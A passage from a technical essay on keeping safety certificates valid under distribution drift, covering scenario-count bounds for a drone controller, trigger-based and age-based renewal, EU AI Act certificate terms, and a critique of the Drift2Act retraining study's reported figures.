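where V_old^(r) is the probability, under the old distribution, that the design fails somewhere within r of the scenario.

If V_now exceeds ε, then V_old^(r) exceeds ε − w/r. A scenario program in d variables therefore gives a wrong certificate with probability at most

$$\binom{N}{d}\left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{w}{r}\right)^{N-d}.$$

(The paper prints the exponent as N + 1 − d, although its argument leaves N − d scenarios to act as a test. The exponential version in its first theorem has a misplaced bracket and, as printed, does not decrease with N.)

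For ten variables, ε = 0.10 and β = 10⁻⁶, this bound requires about 600 scenarios without drift. If winds have shifted by 0.05 metres per second on average and the design must withstand a deviation of 1 metre per second, w/r is 0.05 and the requirement rises to about 1,400. Much of that requirement comes from using an older, looser form of the scenario bound. Campi and Garatti's 2008 theorem requires only 643 scenarios to certify a level of 0.05 without drift.

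By the same inequality, if w grows by at most ω per hour, a design with V_old^(r) ≤ ε stays within the tolerance for r(ε̄ − ε)/ω hours. Doubling r doubles this lifetime without more scenarios, but the controller must be more cautious on every flight, and for a large r there may be no acceptable design. When the age of a scenario matters, older scenarios can have a larger radius.

### Triggers that miss changes

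The operator could renew the certificate whenever an alarm indicates a change, rather than rely on a bound. However, the guarantee for such alarms doesn't cover missed changes.

How soon an alarm can detect a change from the flight log depends largely on the size of the change. Suppose V jumps from 0.01 to 0.15, and a betting alarm tests whether V is still at most 0.10, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Even if the alarm starts at the moment of the jump and uses the best stake, it needs about 380 flights on average. At ten flights a day that takes 38 days, and a monthly calendar would already have prompted a new test. If V jumps to 0.5, an alarm with a suitable stake needs only about ten flights. A trigger based on failures therefore detects large changes quickly, but it needs about as much data as a certificate to detect a modest violation of the tolerance.

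Triggers based on wind measurements or other inputs can react sooner, because they don't have to wait for failures. But they may react to changes that don't affect V and miss others that do. For example, a bent rotor doesn't change the weather data.

### A maximum age with an earlier trigger

The operator can combine the two rules by setting a maximum age from the drift bound and renewing earlier if a trigger fires. As long as the drift bound holds, the maximum age alone keeps V within the tolerance, so a missed trigger doesn't break the guarantee. If the bound fails, the trigger may detect this before the certificate reaches its maximum age.

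The budget needs a reserve for triggered renewals. With a maximum age of 5,000 hours, at most 18 certificates in ten years are due to age, even if the clock restarts after every triggered renewal. The operator can divide half of β equally among these 18 and allocate the other half to triggered renewals on a schedule with exponent 2. Each age-based certificate then needs 340 scenarios. The first triggered renewal needs 293 and the tenth 383, so the operator can tolerate a few false alarms. The triggered tests need fresh scenarios because the flight log influences their dates.

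How much the trigger helps depends mostly on how often it fails. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful jumps, after 48 hours on average, and misses the rest altogether:

| Rule | Average time from a jump to the next renewal | Scenarios in ten years, without triggered renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly calendar | 365 hours | 43,560 |
| Monthly calendar with trigger | 111 hours | 45,240 |
| Maximum age of 5,000 hours | 2,500 hours | 5,868 |
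| Maximum age of 5,000 hours with trigger | 538 hours | 6,120 |

With the longer maximum age, the trigger cuts the exposure by almost 80%, but the monthly calendar still does better. Missed jumps account for 500 of the 538 hours. An operator who worries about jumps that the drift bound doesn't cover should therefore shorten the maximum age as well as improve the trigger. At a given detection rate, money for extra scenarios is best spent on shortening the maximum age.

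Legal certificates can also have a fixed term and be withdrawn before it ends. Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the certificates that independent assessment bodies issue for high-risk AI systems are valid for at most five years for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. A provider can obtain an extension after a reassessment. If the body finds before then that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

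These limits are the same whether a system's environment is stable or changing fast, so they are not derived from drift. Such certificates also do not state a violation probability. For comparison, for the drone's certificate at ε = 0.05 to last four years with a tolerance of 0.10, ρ could be at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a seventh of the slower rate used above.

### Drift2Act against a retraining schedule

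*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, March 2026) compares a system that responds to drift with one that follows a schedule. The drift-based method, Drift2Act, manages a deployed classifier whose inputs change over time. It estimates the type of drift from unlabelled signals, such as a change in the classifier's internal representations or a rise in its uncertainty. These signals influence how many labels the system requests and which remedy it chooses. A certificate determines whether the classifier may continue to operate.

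For the certificate, the system draws random predictions from a recent window and obtains their correct labels. If n labels show an error rate R̂, the upper bound on the error rate in the whole window is

$$U_t=\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\beta_t}},\qquad \beta_t=\frac{6\beta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

The confidence budget β is divided twice, each time into shares that shrink as an inverse square. The first division gives each time step t a share β_t. The second splits β_t across every possible number of labels n at that step, which puts the factor n² inside the logarithm and allows the system to stop requesting labels at any point. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − β.

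While U_t is within the tolerance, the system makes only corrections that need few resources, such as recalibrating the classifier's confidence. Once U_t exceeds the tolerance, the classifier abstains and hands cases over, for instance to a person, while the system prepares to restore an earlier version or retrain. Minimum waiting times limit how often it can restore or retrain.

The experiments used three image streams: Camelyon17, with tissue images from one hospital after another; DomainNet, which switches between styles such as sketches and paintings; and a stream of small CIFAR images with artificial changes. The tolerance was 0.20, β was 0.05, and labels arrived after 50 steps. The scheduled system retrained every 1,200 steps regardless of drift signals. A third system followed the drift signals without a certificate. The study set the cost of retraining at 12 units, restoring an old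 version at 1.5 and a label at 0.05.

| Stream | Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| | Drift signals, no certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| | Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| DomainNet | Scheduled retraining | 45.0 | 14 | 132 |
| | Drift signals, no certificate | 22.5 | 11 | 141 |
| | Drift2Act | 29.8 | 1 | 88 |
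| CIFAR | Scheduled retraining | 36.0 | 10 | 92 |
| | Drift signals, no certificate | 16.8 | 8 | 84 |
| | Drift2Act | 21.2 | 0 | 58 |

Compared with scheduled retraining, following the drift signals alone roughly halved the cost but made the classifier only slightly safer. Most of the improvement in safety came with the certificate and the option to abstain. The scheduled system had neither, and it retrained at one fixed interval. The experiments therefore don't show how Drift2Act would compare with a system that is recertified on a schedule and abstains when a certificate is refused.

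The reported figures are also inconsistent. Lamaakal and colleagues define a violation as a time step at which the risk exceeds the tolerance, and the recovery time as the number of steps after a change until the risk is back within the tolerance. By these definitions, a recovery time of 62 steps implies at least 62 violations, but the table reports none. They must have counted at least one of the two quantities differently.

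The costs are also hard to interpret, because the reported totals seem to leave out the certificate's labels. By the formula above, a window at step 1,000 with an observed error rate of 10% needs about 1,630 labels to bring U_t down to 0.20. These would cost 81.5 units, more than three times the reported total for Camelyon17. In the algorithm as written, the system buys these labels before it chooses an action and deducts them from a separate labelling budget, while the total cost adds up only the actions. If the labels were counted, Drift2Act might well be more expensive than the schedule.

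The certificate bounds the error rate only for a window of recent predictions, which ends 50 steps before the present because labels arrive late. If conditions changed 30 steps ago, the window contains none of the affected predictions. A certificate for the present or the future would need a drift allowance for the age of the window, as the drone's does, and a further allowance for the difference between the error rate in one window and the underlying probability of an error. Drift2Act has no drift bound from which to calculate the drift allowance. It can renew its certificate at every step and respond to the result, but it can't determine how long any certificate will remain valid.
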